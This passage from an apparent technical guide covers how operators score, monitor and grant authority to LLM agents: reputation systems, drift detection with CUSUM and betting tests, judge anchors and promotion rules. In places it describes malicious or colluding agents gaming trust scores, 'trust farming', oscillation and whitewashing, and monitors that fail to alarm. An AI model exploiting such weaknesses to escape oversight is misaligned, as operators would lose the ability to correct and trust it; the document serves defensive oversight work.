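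Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, keep an agent's quality as a worker separate from its honesty as a witness. Each agent holds beta ratings of its peers' work and of their reports. Before accepting a report, it compares the report's mean with the mean of its own current belief and divides the difference by their combined uncertainty. A report that differs too much fails the test and lowers the witness's standing. (The printed formulas give an unreliable witness a high trust rating and then admit witnesses with high ratings, so anyone implementing them should check the direction.)

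This test is weakest when an agent knows nothing about a newcomer and most needs second-hand evidence. Its belief is uniform, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289. Even a report that the newcomer always fails, backed by thousands of claimed observations, differs from that belief by only 0.5 ÷ 0.289 = 1.73 standard deviations. If the threshold is higher than that, the agent accepts every report about the newcomer. It then adds a fixed fraction of each report's claimed observations to its own counts, with no cap. At a fraction of one tenth, a liar who claims 1,000 observations adds 100.

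The system still did well on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. With three adversarial agents out of five, it answered 83.0% correctly with the reputation system and 33.3% without it. With no adversaries, the gain was only 1.3 percentage points, from 86.9% to 88.2%. Li and colleagues switched the whole reputation system on or off, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from witness reports and how much from each agent's own checks.

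### EigenTrust and MiniRep

EigenTrust, which Stanford researchers designed for file-sharing networks, extends second-hand trust to chains of opinion. For each peer, an agent subtracts the number of bad experiences from the number of good ones and sets any negative result to zero. It then divides each result by the total of all the results, so that its trust in its peers adds up to 1. An agent's overall score is the sum of the trust that others place in it, weighted by their own scores. Because the scores depend on one another, the algorithm starts with equal scores and repeats the calculation until they barely change.

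Suppose agent A divides its trust 0.8 to B and 0.2 to C, B gives all its trust to A, and C divides its trust equally between A and B. The scores settle at 0.476 for A, 0.429 for B and 0.095 for C. Each score is a share of the group's trust, so the scores always add up to 1. They don't estimate how often each agent is right, and they might not change if all three agents became equally worse. Two colluding agents that trust only each other can keep whatever trust reaches them. Implementations usually limit this by sending a fixed share of trust back to a chosen set of agents at every step.

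*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared its own method with EigenTrust, the beta system and others. Ten language-model agents answered the same questions, and the experiment combined their answers by a vote weighted by reputation. This weighting can backfire when malicious agents have high reputations. For example, three malicious agents with weights of 0.95 outvote seven honest ones with weights of 0.40, by 2.85 to 2.80.

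MiniRep therefore also examines the current answers. A small language model estimates whether each answer is correct, and another model looks for signs of manipulation. A good history can't fully protect a suspicious answer. MiniRep also limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same underlying model. The comparison used 100 tasks from each of three datasets, with three of the ten agents malicious. These are the average scores under attack:

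| Task | Best other method | MiniRep |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 54.37% (beta) | 61.95% |
| Emotion labelling, exact match | 19.59% (beta) | 21.16% |
| Emotion labelling, partial credit | 34.87% (beta) | 33.94% |
| Programming | 77.92% (EigenTrust) | 78.15% |

The gain is large only in mathematics. MiniRep also beat a simple majority vote there when no agent was malicious, by 66.75% to 59.25%, so part of its advantage probably comes from checking the answers. The other reputation methods could use only past performance. Zhang and colleagues report no significance tests. The agents answered separately, without debating.

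The comparison also provides little evidence about second-hand trust. The agents never rated one another, so Zhang and colleagues used the same quality scores as every rater's opinions. When all raters agree, passing trust from one rater to another makes no difference, and an agent's EigenTrust score is a weighted average of its share of the good results and an equal share for every agent.

### Reputation in open marketplaces

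Evidence from a deployed system is much less encouraging. ERC-8004 is a public standard for registering AI agents on blockchains and posting feedback about them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected all ERC-8004 feedback on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. About 99% or more of the records contained no evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, showed signs of being Sybils, meaning fake identities under common control. Their accounts traced back to a shared source of money, which suggests coordination but doesn't prove it.

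The standard accepts almost any number as a rating, and its built-in summary is a plain average. One agent's 1,552 ratings averaged 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. In the beta system with equal weights, that rating could have added only one failure. But the beta system does not by itself protect against someone who opens 1,000 accounts, and a typical fake rating cost between $0.0027 and $0.055. When Xiong and colleagues removed the suspicious feedback, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base had no feedback left, so a beta system would return them all to the starting score of 0.5.

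Payments are harder to fake than ratings, as long as some of the money has to go to a stranger. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates sellers using 66 million payments between agents, worth $6.1 million in total. Suppose a buyer has paid seller P $5, and another customer has paid P $3 and an unfamiliar seller Q $10. These payments link the buyer to Q, and the link counts as $3 of support for Q because the smallest of the three payments is $3. To fake the link by posing as the other customer, Q's owner would have to pay P $3 and lose that money.

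In simulated attacks on the ratings seen by 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost the attacker 20% of what those buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% for a common method that counts shared customers. The defence assumes that the attacker controls none of the sellers the buyer already uses. Ramji and colleagues judged the ratings by how well they predicted which new seller a buyer would pay next. The best version ranked that seller first for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by number of customers. But a payment shows only that somebody bought the service, and a seller can attract many buyers before they find out that its work is poor.

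## Updating the score as behaviour changes

A trust score based on a long record is slow to reflect a change in the agent's behaviour. Suppose the refund shop has audited 1,000 refunds and found 20 wrong, or 2%. A software update then raises the error rate to 6%. Over the next 15 days, at ten audits a day, the shop finds about nine more wrong refunds, which raises the overall rate to only 2.5% (29 in 1,150). In that time the agent issues about 240 more wrong refunds than it would have at the old rate, costing the shop $19,200. The overall rate would take another 85 days to reach 4%.

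An agent's behaviour can change without its operator changing anything, because many agents run on a model that another company hosts and updates. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) lists several studies of this. One found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Another tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

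These studies tested models rather than agents at work. There is less evidence that agents get worse through long use alone. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, but that figure comes from a simulation rather than deployed agents, and it depends on the simulation's assumptions about how agents decline.

### Forgetting old evidence

The usual remedy is a forgetting factor. With a factor of 0.99, the shop multiplies its counts of successes and failures by 0.99 at every audit and then adds the new result. A result from 69 audits ago has half its original weight, because 0.99^69 ≈ 0.5. The counts level off at a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100, so the score is based on the equivalent of about 100 audits at most, however long the agent has been working.

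With this factor, the estimated error rate would reach about 5.1% after 150 audits at the new rate, instead of 2.5%. It would also be noisier. Even if the true rate stayed at 2%, the estimate would typically be off by about one percentage point in either direction, depending on which refunds the staff happened to audit.

A short memory also limits how low a failure rate the audits can establish. At 95% confidence, 100 clean audits show only that the agent fails less than about 3% of the time, since 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03. If the operator keeps only the last 50 audits and all are clean, they show that the rate is below 5.8%. Showing a rate below 1% takes 299 clean audits, which requires a forgetting factor of at least 0.9967 and so a half-life of about 207 audits, or three weeks at the shop's pace. The shop could instead calculate two scores from the same audits, one with a long memory to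 decide how much authority to give the agent and one with a short memory to detect new problems.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, the study of negotiating language models, compared four forgetting factors, each applied once per episode:

| Forgetting factor | Adversaries detected | Misidentification rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| 0.7 | 89.8% | 2.5% |
| 0.9 | 91.0% | 2.0% |
| 1.0 (no forgetting) | 89.8% | 2.0% |

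Forgetting quickly did more harm than not forgetting at all, and the best setting gained only 1.2 percentage points. The negotiations all used a setting of 0.9. The results for the other settings come from recalculating the scores afterwards with the same evidence, so they don't show how the agents would have behaved with different scores.

*SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a memory store that several agents share, with a trust score to stop any of them from filling it with false information. Unlike methods that forget old signals, it gives new signals less weight as an agent's history grows. Each signal changes the score by a set amount divided by 1 + 0.01*n*, where *n* is the number of signals so far. Flagged content lowers a new agent's score by 0.03, but lowers the score of an agent with 1,000 earlier signals by only 0.0027. All agents start at 1 and lose the right to write or delete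 below 0.3. A new agent would reach that point after about 27 flags in a row. An agent with 1,000 earlier signals and a score of 1 would need about 290, although an attacker who took it over could do as much damage with each entry as one using a new agent.

### Scores that move in fixed steps

Many designs skip the statistics and simply add or subtract points. ACGP's *Trust System*, part of a published protocol for governing agents, adds 0.02 for a successful action and subtracts 0.10 for a blocked one, on a scale from 0 to 1. It has other adjustments too, such as −0.08 when a person overrides the agent, but these two are enough to show the problem. If a share *b* of actions ends in a block, the average change per action is

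0.02 × (1 − *b*) − 0.10 × *b*

This is positive whenever *b* is less than one in six. Any agent below that rate will therefore climb to the maximum and stay near it, apart from short dips. These are the long-run averages:

| Share of actions blocked | Average fixed-step score | Share of actions not blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.993 | 0.98 |
| 6% | 0.972 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.925 | 0.90 |

An agent with one in ten of its actions blocked would spend most of its time in the band from 0.9 to 1.0, which ACGP labels "Excellent". Tripling the refund agent's error rate would lower its average score by about 0.02, even if the shop's software blocked every mistake. Any mistake the software didn't block would count as a success. A block would have to lower the score 24 times as much as a success raises it to put the break-even point at 4%, between the old error rate and the new one. In ACGP, a block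 lowers the score five times as much.

Nomotic's *Dynamic Trust* documents another governance system, which adds 0.01 to an agent's trust score for each success and subtracts 0.05 for each broken rule. The ratio is the same, so the break-even point is also one in six. According to the documentation, the larger penalty prevents "trust farming", in which an agent rushes through easy actions to earn trust for one dangerous action. But the penalty only affects an agent that breaks a rule along the way. An agent that starts at 0.5 and makes no mistakes passes 0.7 after 21 successes, and Nomotic then begins to decide some borderline actions in its favour. The refund agent could reach that level in little more than an hour. Nomotic limits the damage, because by default trust can move an action's overall score by no more than 10%.

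Nomotic also lowers trust when an agent departs from its usual behaviour, even if it breaks no rule. A drift score between 0.2 and 0.4 lowers trust by 0.008 at each check. Each success adds 0.01, so an agent's trust could keep rising while it drifted, even if the system checked after every action. A formal drift alert subtracts 0.02 or 0.05, depending on severity.

Like AgentCap's score, a fixed-step score can still work as a quick brake, but not as an estimate of reliability.

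### Clock time or number of actions

A scoring system can give less weight to old results based on how many newer results there are or how much time has passed. According to *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026), the original beta system uses each result's position in the sequence, while some later trust models use its age.

ACGP keeps a separate total, which it calls trust debt, that grows when reviewers or software flag an action. The debt shrinks with clock time, by 5% every 24 hours, so a debt of 0.5 falls to about 0.35 after one week and 0.24 after two. The refund agent takes 5,600 actions in two weeks, which would be plenty of evidence that a problem had gone away, but its debt would shrink by the same amount if the shop had switched it off for those two weeks and had no new evidence.

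Nomotic moves an idle agent's trust score towards the baseline of 0.5 by 0.01 an hour, so an agent at 0.8 returns to 0.5 after about 30 hours. This makes some sense for a high score, because the world may have changed while the agent was idle. But if the rule also applies to low scores, an agent at 0.2 could recover to 0.5 by doing nothing for 30 hours.

Lowering a trust score by clock time suits risks that grow as time passes. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) scores skills, which are add-on packages that give an agent new abilities. Trust in a skill halves about every 69 days after its last update, whether or not anyone uses it, because attackers may find holes that nobody has fixed. An update prompts a fresh evaluation.

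An alarm based on recent errors can fail badly if it uses clock time to decide what counts as recent. Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, shows why with a simple monitor. Each error adds 0.15 to a running total, the total halves every 150 seconds, and the alarm is on whenever the total is at least 0.7. If an agent makes an error on every third action and acts every 1.5 seconds, the total barely shrinks between errors and passes 0.7 at the fifth error. If the same agent acts once a minute, the total loses more than half its value between errors and never gets above 0.27. The alarm therefore stays on at the faster speed and never sounds at the slower one, even though the agent makes the same number of errors per action.

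Modgil tested this on 20 recorded runs of an agent fixing software bugs, using a more elaborate monitor that tracked a simulated "frustration" level. The recordings had no timings, so he replayed each run with different gaps between actions. With gaps of one second or less, the level passed the alarm threshold in all 20 runs and stayed above it. With gaps of 60 seconds it passed the threshold in one run, and with 150 seconds or more it never did. The simple monitor also raised alarms in every run at the shortest gaps and in none at the longest. A monitor that subtracted a fixed amount per action, rather than per second, raised its alarms at the same actions whatever the gap.

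Modgil also timed a real agent loop running GPT-5.4 mini and found a median gap of 1.53 seconds between actions, well within the range where the monitor alarms constantly. The first version of the paper applied this result to autonomous coding in general. A later correction limits the claim to the set-up he measured, because a companion paper found that a production system with larger models acted more slowly. In that system's shorter sessions, the monitor had too little evidence to reach its maximum. The same monitor can therefore fail in opposite ways in two deployments, and an operator can't tell which failure to expect without measuring the gap between actions.

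When the alarm sounded only as the total first crossed the threshold, and not again until the total had dropped below a lower threshold, the number of alarms fell to at most three per run. This stops the constant alarms but doesn't show that the remaining ones come at useful moments. On the one run that people had labelled, none of the alarms matched a point where at least two annotators would have stepped in.

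### A running test for change

A score with a short memory shows the current error rate, but the operator must still judge when a rise is large enough to matter. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, provides a formula for deciding this. E. S. Page published the method in 1954, and statisticians now use it to watch for rising death rates in hospitals, among other things. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (Gomon, Fiocco and colleagues, 2023) gives the version for outcomes that are either good or bad.

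The operator names an acceptable failure rate and a rate that would call for action. The shop might choose 2% and 6%. It then keeps a running total *S*, starting at 0, and updates it after every audit:

- after a wrong refund, add ln(0.06 ÷ 0.02) = 1.099;
- after a correct refund, add ln(0.94 ÷ 0.98), which is −0.042;
- if *S* falls below 0, set it back to 0.

Each step measures how much better the result fits the 6% error rate than the 2% rate. A wrong refund is three times as likely at 6%, so it raises the total a lot. A correct refund is only slightly less likely at 6%, so it lowers the total a little. The total can't fall below 0, which prevents a long good record from hiding a later change.

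With an alarm threshold of 4, four wrong refunds within 13 audits are enough to raise the alarm from a standing start, as are five within 40. If the true rate is 2%, the total falls by an average of 0.019 per audit and hovers near 0. If it rises to 6%, the total climbs by

0.06 × 1.099 − 0.94 × 0.042 ≈ 0.027

per audit, so it reaches 4 after about 150 audits. Other thresholds give a different balance between delay and false alarms:

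| Threshold | Audits to detect a rise to 6% | Average audits between false alarms at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 112 | 1,300 |
| 4 | 150 | 3,900 |
| 5 | 187 | 11,000 |

The middle column is slightly cautious, because the floor at 0 makes the average delay about 23 audits shorter in each case. At ten audits a day, a threshold of 4 means a false alarm about once every 13 months. Gomon and colleagues describe choosing the threshold by deciding how often the operator can tolerate a false alarm. Two free packages for the statistical language R, spc and vlad, do the calculation.

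CUSUM uses the audits efficiently but can't make up for having too few. The table's estimate is that the shop would detect the rise after 15 days and $19,200 of extra losses. Doubling the audits to 20 a day would cost another $40 a day and save about $9,600 each time the error rate jumped like this, which pays off if such jumps happen more often than about once every eight months.

The test also depends on the rates the operator chose. With these settings, it is poor at detecting a rise from 2% to 3.5%, because the total still falls on average at 3.5%. A shop that cares about smaller changes should set the second rate lower and accept a longer wait.

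A change in the work can also be mistaken for a change in the agent. In the earlier example, the agent got 1% of routine refunds and 5% of disputed ones wrong. If disputed refunds grew from a quarter of the work to half, the overall error rate would rise from 2% to 3% even though the agent handled both kinds as well as before. Hospitals have the same problem when they admit sicker patients, so Gomon and colleagues also describe a version that gives each case its own expected failure rate. With the shop's figures, a correct disputed refund would lower the total by 0.10, and a correct routine one by 0.02.

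*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring language models in general as a problem of trading false alarms against detection delay. It also warns that a fixed baseline may be inadequate when agents learn or face inputs that adapt to them.

### False alarms from repeated tests

Many operators might instead repeat an ordinary significance test whenever a new result arrives. A single test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20, and running it hundreds of times makes a false alarm much more likely.

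Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, ran a z-test on a rolling window after every observation in streams of 1,200 items, using scores for chatbot answers from one dataset and for summaries from another. Where nothing had changed, the test still raised an alarm on 75% of the answer streams and 67% of the summary streams. Where there was a real change, it sometimes raised an alarm before the change happened. Gomon and colleagues warn of the same problem in hospital monitoring, where analysts may redraw a chart for one period after another until a hospital appears to stand out.

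Li's alternative works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each new observation that the scores have shifted. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so the chance that the stake ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1%. Li ran ten of these series in parallel on the chatbot answers, one for a rise and one for a fall in each of five quality measures. With a 1% limit on each series, the overall chance of a false alarm was at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasted. In the experiment, false alarms occurred in about 3% of streams.

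Many companies have a language model grade their product's output. That model, the judge, can change too, so a falling score may mean that the product got worse or that the judge changed. Li's study mainly aimed to tell which. Li set aside 200 items that people had already scored, called anchors, and had the current judge score one of them again after every five ordinary items. The anchors never change, so if the judge's scores for them move, the judge must have changed. When the product and judge alarms both go off, the method attributes the change to the judge unless the product alarm came first by more than a set number of items.

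Li tested this with real changes of judge. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash made the grading slightly more lenient. The monitor detected the change in all 60 runs with chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 with summaries, typically after about 500 items. With only 50 anchors, scored a quarter as often, it detected the change in four of 60 runs on each dataset. A calibrated Page–Hinkley test, which is closely related to CUSUM, kept false alarms low but detected the change in only 8% of the answer streams and 40% of the summary streams.

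A stricter grading prompt was a harder test because it made the product look worse by lowering its scores. Even with the widest margin Li tried, 300 items, the method wrongly attributed the lower scores to the product in ten of 120 runs with chatbot answers and in none of 120 with summaries. It was worse at detecting real declines in the product, missing 17 of 60 in the answer data. All these runs used existing datasets with changes that Li inserted, so they provide little evidence of how often judges change in practice.

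If the shop uses a language model for its audits, it also needs anchors to check whether the model's standards have changed. A few hundred old refunds with settled answers would be enough, as long as the refund policy stays the same. Planted cases serve the same purpose for human auditors. Without these checks, the shop can't tell whether a rise in recorded errors comes from a stricter auditor or a worse agent.

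### Watching behaviour before outcomes go wrong

All these tests respond only to bad results. An operator can also watch what the agent does and raise an alarm when the pattern changes, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. At the shop, the operator could track the share of requests that the agent approves, refuses, drafts or passes to a person.

de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, compared the two approaches in a simulation. The three work at the Santander bank's AI laboratory. Their simulated agents chose among eight kinds of action, one of them prohibited, and the monitors saw 400 decisions at each step. The behavioural monitor compared the mix of actions with the expected mix, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure that is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.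 The outcome monitor counted prohibited actions. Both had thresholds that gave false alarms in no more than 5% of clean runs.

The behavioural monitor raised its alarm a median of 65 steps before prohibited actions reached the violation level, compared with 12 steps for the outcome monitor. But the simulation's design created this advantage, because in every run with drift the agents spent 70 steps shuffling their permitted actions before turning to the prohibited one, and only the behavioural monitor could detect anything during those steps. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't show that the behavioural monitor is better in general.

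The refund agent could easily drift without giving such a warning. After a bad update, it might approve the same share of requests as before but approve the wrong ones, so the mix of actions would look normal while the error rate tripled. A rush of returns after Christmas, on the other hand, would change the mix and raise an alarm even if every decision was correct. Behavioural monitoring doesn't need an auditor to judge each action, so it makes sense as an early prompt to audit more. But an alarm from it is weaker grounds for lowering the score than a wrong refund.

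### When to reset the score

The tests described so far are meant to detect unannounced changes. An operator who makes a change can update the score without waiting for a test.

A new model should normally reset the score, but the shop can keep some of what it knows because the new model works with the same tools, policy and customers. It could use the old record at a tenth of its weight as a prior for the beta calculation. The agent's 294 correct and 6 wrong refunds would then count as 29.4 and 0.6, and its 5% lower bound would fall from 0.961 to about 0.88. The tenth is a judgement, but the lower bound would at least reflect that the shop knows much less than it did the day before.

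A prompt change is harder to classify, because it can be as small as a spelling correction or as large as a new refund policy, but the operator can measure its effect. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing every update to the model, tools, policies or search index on a fixed set of old requests and a fresh set of unfamiliar ones. The operator then calculates the share of requests for which the old and new versions produce different outcomes, such as answering, refusing or passing the case to a person.

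That share should be compared with how often the old version gives a different answer when it receives the same request twice. The study of the 2023 GPT models found that repeating a question to the same version changed the answer 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other. If the refund agent's old version differs from itself on 5% of requests and the new version differs from it on 8%, the update may have changed little. If the new version differs on 20%, the shop should treat it as a new agent. The measure also misses differences within the same outcome. Two versions that both issue a refund count as agreeing even if one pays $40 and the other $400, so *RADE* recommends scoring correctness separately.

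An agent that gets a new tool needs a new score for the actions the tool makes possible. If the shop lets the agent issue store credit, the agent's record with card refunds is little evidence of how well it will do that. The shop should also recheck the old score, because the model will read the new tool's description on every request, which may affect how it handles ordinary refunds.

A provider may change a model without telling the operator. Some providers let customers request a fixed version, which removes most of the risk until the provider withdraws that version. Otherwise, the shop can run its fixed set of old requests every night and compare the answers with the previous night's. This would often reveal an abrupt change within a day, whereas CUSUM on ten audits a day would take about two weeks.

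A reset after a failure needs more care than one after an update. ACGP lets an administrator reset trust after an investigation, and its example sets the new score to 0.7, the bottom of the band it labels "Good". A fresh start may be justified if the investigation found the cause and somebody fixed it, but the fixed agent has no track record yet. The shop should also keep the old failures on file so that a supplier can't clear an agent's bad record just by releasing a new version.

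### Agents that change on purpose

Research on reputation in online markets and file-sharing networks has long dealt with participants who deliberately change their behaviour. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) defines two patterns. In oscillation, someone builds a good reputation and then exploits it, possibly several times. In whitewashing, someone with a bad record abandons their identity and starts again under a new one. With AI agents, the person behind either pattern could be the agent's owner or an attacker who has taken it over, or conceivably the model itself could be responsible.

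Forgetting old results helps against oscillation. If the operator never forgot anything, it would take 42 consecutive failures to bring the beta score of an agent with 990 good results and 10 bad ones below 0.95. With a forgetting factor of 0.99 and the same past error rate, it would take four. Gkorou and colleagues note that a short history forces participants to behave well continuously, and that eBay and eLance used windows of one or six months for this reason. But they add that short windows delete useful information about participants with long good records.

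The forgetting factor also clears an exploiter's record sooner, since each failure loses half its weight after 69 more results. An operator can reduce this effect by forgetting failures more slowly than successes. The score will then understate the agent's reliability, so it is no longer calibrated, but an agent that cheats must behave well for longer to recover its score. No updating rule helps against an agent that needs to betray the operator only once, which is another reason not to let an agent delete the customer database, whatever its score.

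Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed whitewashing with a repeated game in which strangers are paired and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the partner gets −1. When identities are fixed and everyone can see the history, players can sustain full cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. But if new identities are free, a player can cheat, collect 2, change names and meet the next partner as a newcomer with no record of cheating.

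Cooperation can survive if newcomers must "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment at first. A player who cheats then gains 1 in this round (2 instead of 1) but loses 2 in the next (−1 instead of 1), when they return as a newcomer under a new name. Cheating and changing names therefore no longer benefits anyone who is at least 50% likely to play another round. However, honest newcomers are treated just as badly. Friedman and Resnick prove that, if players occasionally make mistakes or a few are malicious, no stable arrangement can achieve much more cooperation than this one.

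A low starting score makes a new agent earn trust. ACGP recommends starting at 0.5 to 0.6, and the beta system's uniform prior gives 0.5. *SuperLocalMemory* starts every agent at the maximum of 1, so an agent that had fallen below 0.3 and lost its right to write could regain that right at once if its owner could register it under another name.

Friedman and Resnick discuss two ways to treat newcomers better. An entry fee makes each new identity expensive, but it also keeps out honest participants who stand to gain little. They prefer anonymous identifiers that each person can obtain only once per community. This is simpler inside a single company, because the operator assigns the identities. The shop can tie an agent's record to its supplier and the people responsible for it, so renaming the agent doesn't erase its history. In an open marketplace, where one owner can run thousands of agents,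 somebody would have to check that a "new" agent has a new owner.

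## Raising and lowering an agent's authority

A trust score does nothing until the operator ties it to permissions. Most designs do this with a few authority levels and a score at which the agent moves from one level to the next. The refund shop might use these:

| Level | What the refund agent may do | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read requests and the refund policy | Handle every refund |
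| 2 | Draft refunds | Approve each one before the money goes out |
| 3 | Issue refunds up to $50 | Approve larger ones and audit a sample of the rest |
| 4 | Issue refunds up to $200 | Approve larger ones and audit a sample of the rest |

### What a level covers

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from operating the agent directly to only observing it. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so an operator can keep a very capable agent at a low level.

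An agent can have different levels of authority for different kinds of work. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a design for running agents inside a business, sets a separate level for each skill. A sales agent may assess new leads without supervision but only draft contract terms for a person to review. Some actions always need approval, including refunds above a set amount.

At the shop, a review costs $4 and a mistake costs $80, so reviewing saves money only if more than 5% of the refunds are wrong, assuming the reviewer catches every mistake. Letting the agent issue its 300 routine refunds alone, with their 1% error rate, saves $1,200 in reviews and costs $240 in mistakes, a gain of $960 a day. The shop only breaks even by reviewing the 100 disputed refunds, which have a 5% error rate. The agent should therefore have more authority over routine refunds than over disputed ones.

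*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) sets separate limits on an agent's permissions, spending, independence and power to delegate. With separate limits, two sets of permissions can't always be ranked. For example, an agent that can issue ten refunds of $200 a day ranks neither above nor below one that can issue 100 refunds of $20. Ranked levels are easier to manage, but they force the operator to widen or narrow all the limits together.

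### Promotion after sustained performance

Designers usually require an agent to perform well for some period before promoting it, so that a short lucky run isn't enough. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, recommends at least three work cycles before the first promotion, five before the second and eight before the third. The error rate must also be below the level's threshold, with no critical errors, and the team must have enough people to do the checking the new level requires.

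*The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, names its levels Intern, Junior, Senior and Principal. An agent must spend at least two weeks as an Intern, four as a Junior and eight as a Senior. It needs more than 95% accuracy to become a Senior and more than 99% to become a Principal. It also needs security checks, evidence of business value, a clean incident record and approval from named people. With 98% accuracy, the refund agent could become a Senior, the level at which the framework allows automated refunds within limits.

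Waiting four weeks to raise a Junior's authority costs the shop $26,880, because approving every action costs $960 a day more than the mistakes it prevents. In that time the shop sees the results of 11,200 reviewed refunds, far more than it needs to estimate the error rate. A few days would give enough refunds but might not show how the agent handles a sale or a holiday rush. The shop should therefore set both a minimum number of checked actions, to estimate the error rate, and a minimum time, to see how the agent handles different conditions.

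Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, give an exact rule based on how often people correct the agent's output. To be promoted in a skill, the agent must meet these conditions:

- its correction rate is lower than it was three evaluation windows earlier;
- the rate is also at or below a fixed limit;
- if an automatic quality scorer is available, enough of the outputs pass it;
- a person has authorised the promotion on the record.

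Under the first condition, an agent that never needs correcting would never qualify, because it can't improve on zero corrections. An agent with a steady error rate would meet the condition only by chance, about a third of the time if the rate is 2% and each window has 50 outputs. Weber and Taneja ran a small pilot of how their system measures and restores output quality, but didn't test the promotion rule.

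They also warn that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped paying attention, and recommend checking with planted cases. GitLab, which makes software-development tools, gives the same warning in its advice on increasing an agent's autonomy. GitLab recommends choosing the required success rate and the number of cases before the trial begins.

Promotion also leaves the shop with less evidence about an agent that can now do more harm. At level 2, staff look at all 400 refunds a day, but at level 4 they may see only the ten audits and the refunds above $200. Raising the audits to 50 a day for the first week after a promotion would cost an extra $1,120 and provide as many audits as five ordinary weeks.

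### Demotion

Most designs make demotion much faster than promotion. *HAIF* demotes an agent after one critical error or after two consecutive cycles with an error rate above the threshold, and it lets any team member demote the agent without formal approval. Weber and Taneja's system demotes an agent automatically when its correction rate is too high, but requires a new human authorisation before the agent can be promoted again.

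This asymmetry makes sense when a late demotion costs more than a mistaken one. At the shop, that depends on how high the agent's error rate has risen. At 6%, its mistakes cost $1,920 a day, only $320 more than reviewing everything. A false alarm that sends a healthy agent back to full review costs $960 a day, so the shop can gather more evidence before responding to a moderate rise. At 20%, the mistakes cost $6,400 a day, and the shop should demote the agent at once. An action that nobody can undo justifies an even quicker response.

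*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system deployed at Microsoft Azure Networking that repairs faults in a cloud network. The system has five levels of authority, from suggesting repairs to refining its own procedures. To move up a level, the agent must meet thresholds on five measures, including its success rate and how often people override it. If it fails too often on one category of incident, the system lowers its level for that category only. If failures rise across all categories, the system can return to giving advice.

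Malik reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of well-understood incidents without human help and that unnecessary repairs occur in less than 5% of cases. These are the company's own figures, given without the number of incidents. The system also limits how many devices an action can affect and reverses repairs that fail, so the results don't show how much the levels contributed.

A demotion must also apply to actions the agent has already started. Suppose a level 4 agent issues a $150 refund, which waits in a payment queue, and the shop demotes the agent to level 2 five minutes later. If the payment software treats everything in the queue as approved, the money still goes out. Shajari solves this by numbering each version of the agent's permissions. Each approval includes the current version number, and the payment software rejects any approval whose number is out of date. Shajari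 tested this with a trading agent's orders and a simulated broker.

### The gap between the two thresholds

If the same score triggers both promotion and demotion, an agent near that score will keep moving back and forth. *Eureka* (2026) analyses this problem in a system that switches between two ways of organising its agents. The system has only an estimate of which way is better, so small errors can make it switch repeatedly. The remedy, called hysteresis, is to use two thresholds, so that the system switches up only above the higher one and back only below the lower one.

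Suppose the shop scores the refund agent on its last 50 audits, promoting it at 98% and demoting it below 98%. Even if the agent is right 98% of the time, it will make two or more mistakes in 50 audits 26% of the time, which puts it below the threshold. If the shop instead demotes the agent only when its score falls below 94%, which takes at least four mistakes, this will happen less than 2% of the time. The drawback is that an agent that has got worse will keep its authority for longer.

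*Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026) describes Microsoft's open-source toolkit for governing agents. The toolkit assigns each agent to one of four "rings" based on a score out of 1,000, with cut-offs at 400, 700 and 900. Operators can change the cut-offs, but mosiddi doesn't describe separate thresholds for promotion and demotion, so an agent scoring around 700 could repeatedly gain and lose permission to coordinate other agents. The score also falls over time if the agent produces no good results, so an agent just above a cut-off can drop a ring by being idle.

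### The AWS design

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* puts these parts together in one architecture. It scores each agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions, using five dimensions:

| Dimension | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25% | Whether the agent completed tasks correctly |
| Safety | 20% | Whether it stayed within its boundaries and permitted tools |
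| Consistency | 20% | Whether its pattern of tool use stayed the same |
| Compliance | 20% | Whether it reasoned before acting and followed the guardrails |
| Efficiency | 15% | Whether it avoided unnecessary retries and waste |

The score determines which of four tiers the agent is in. Each promotion threshold is five points above the bottom of the tier, while demotion happens at the bottom itself:

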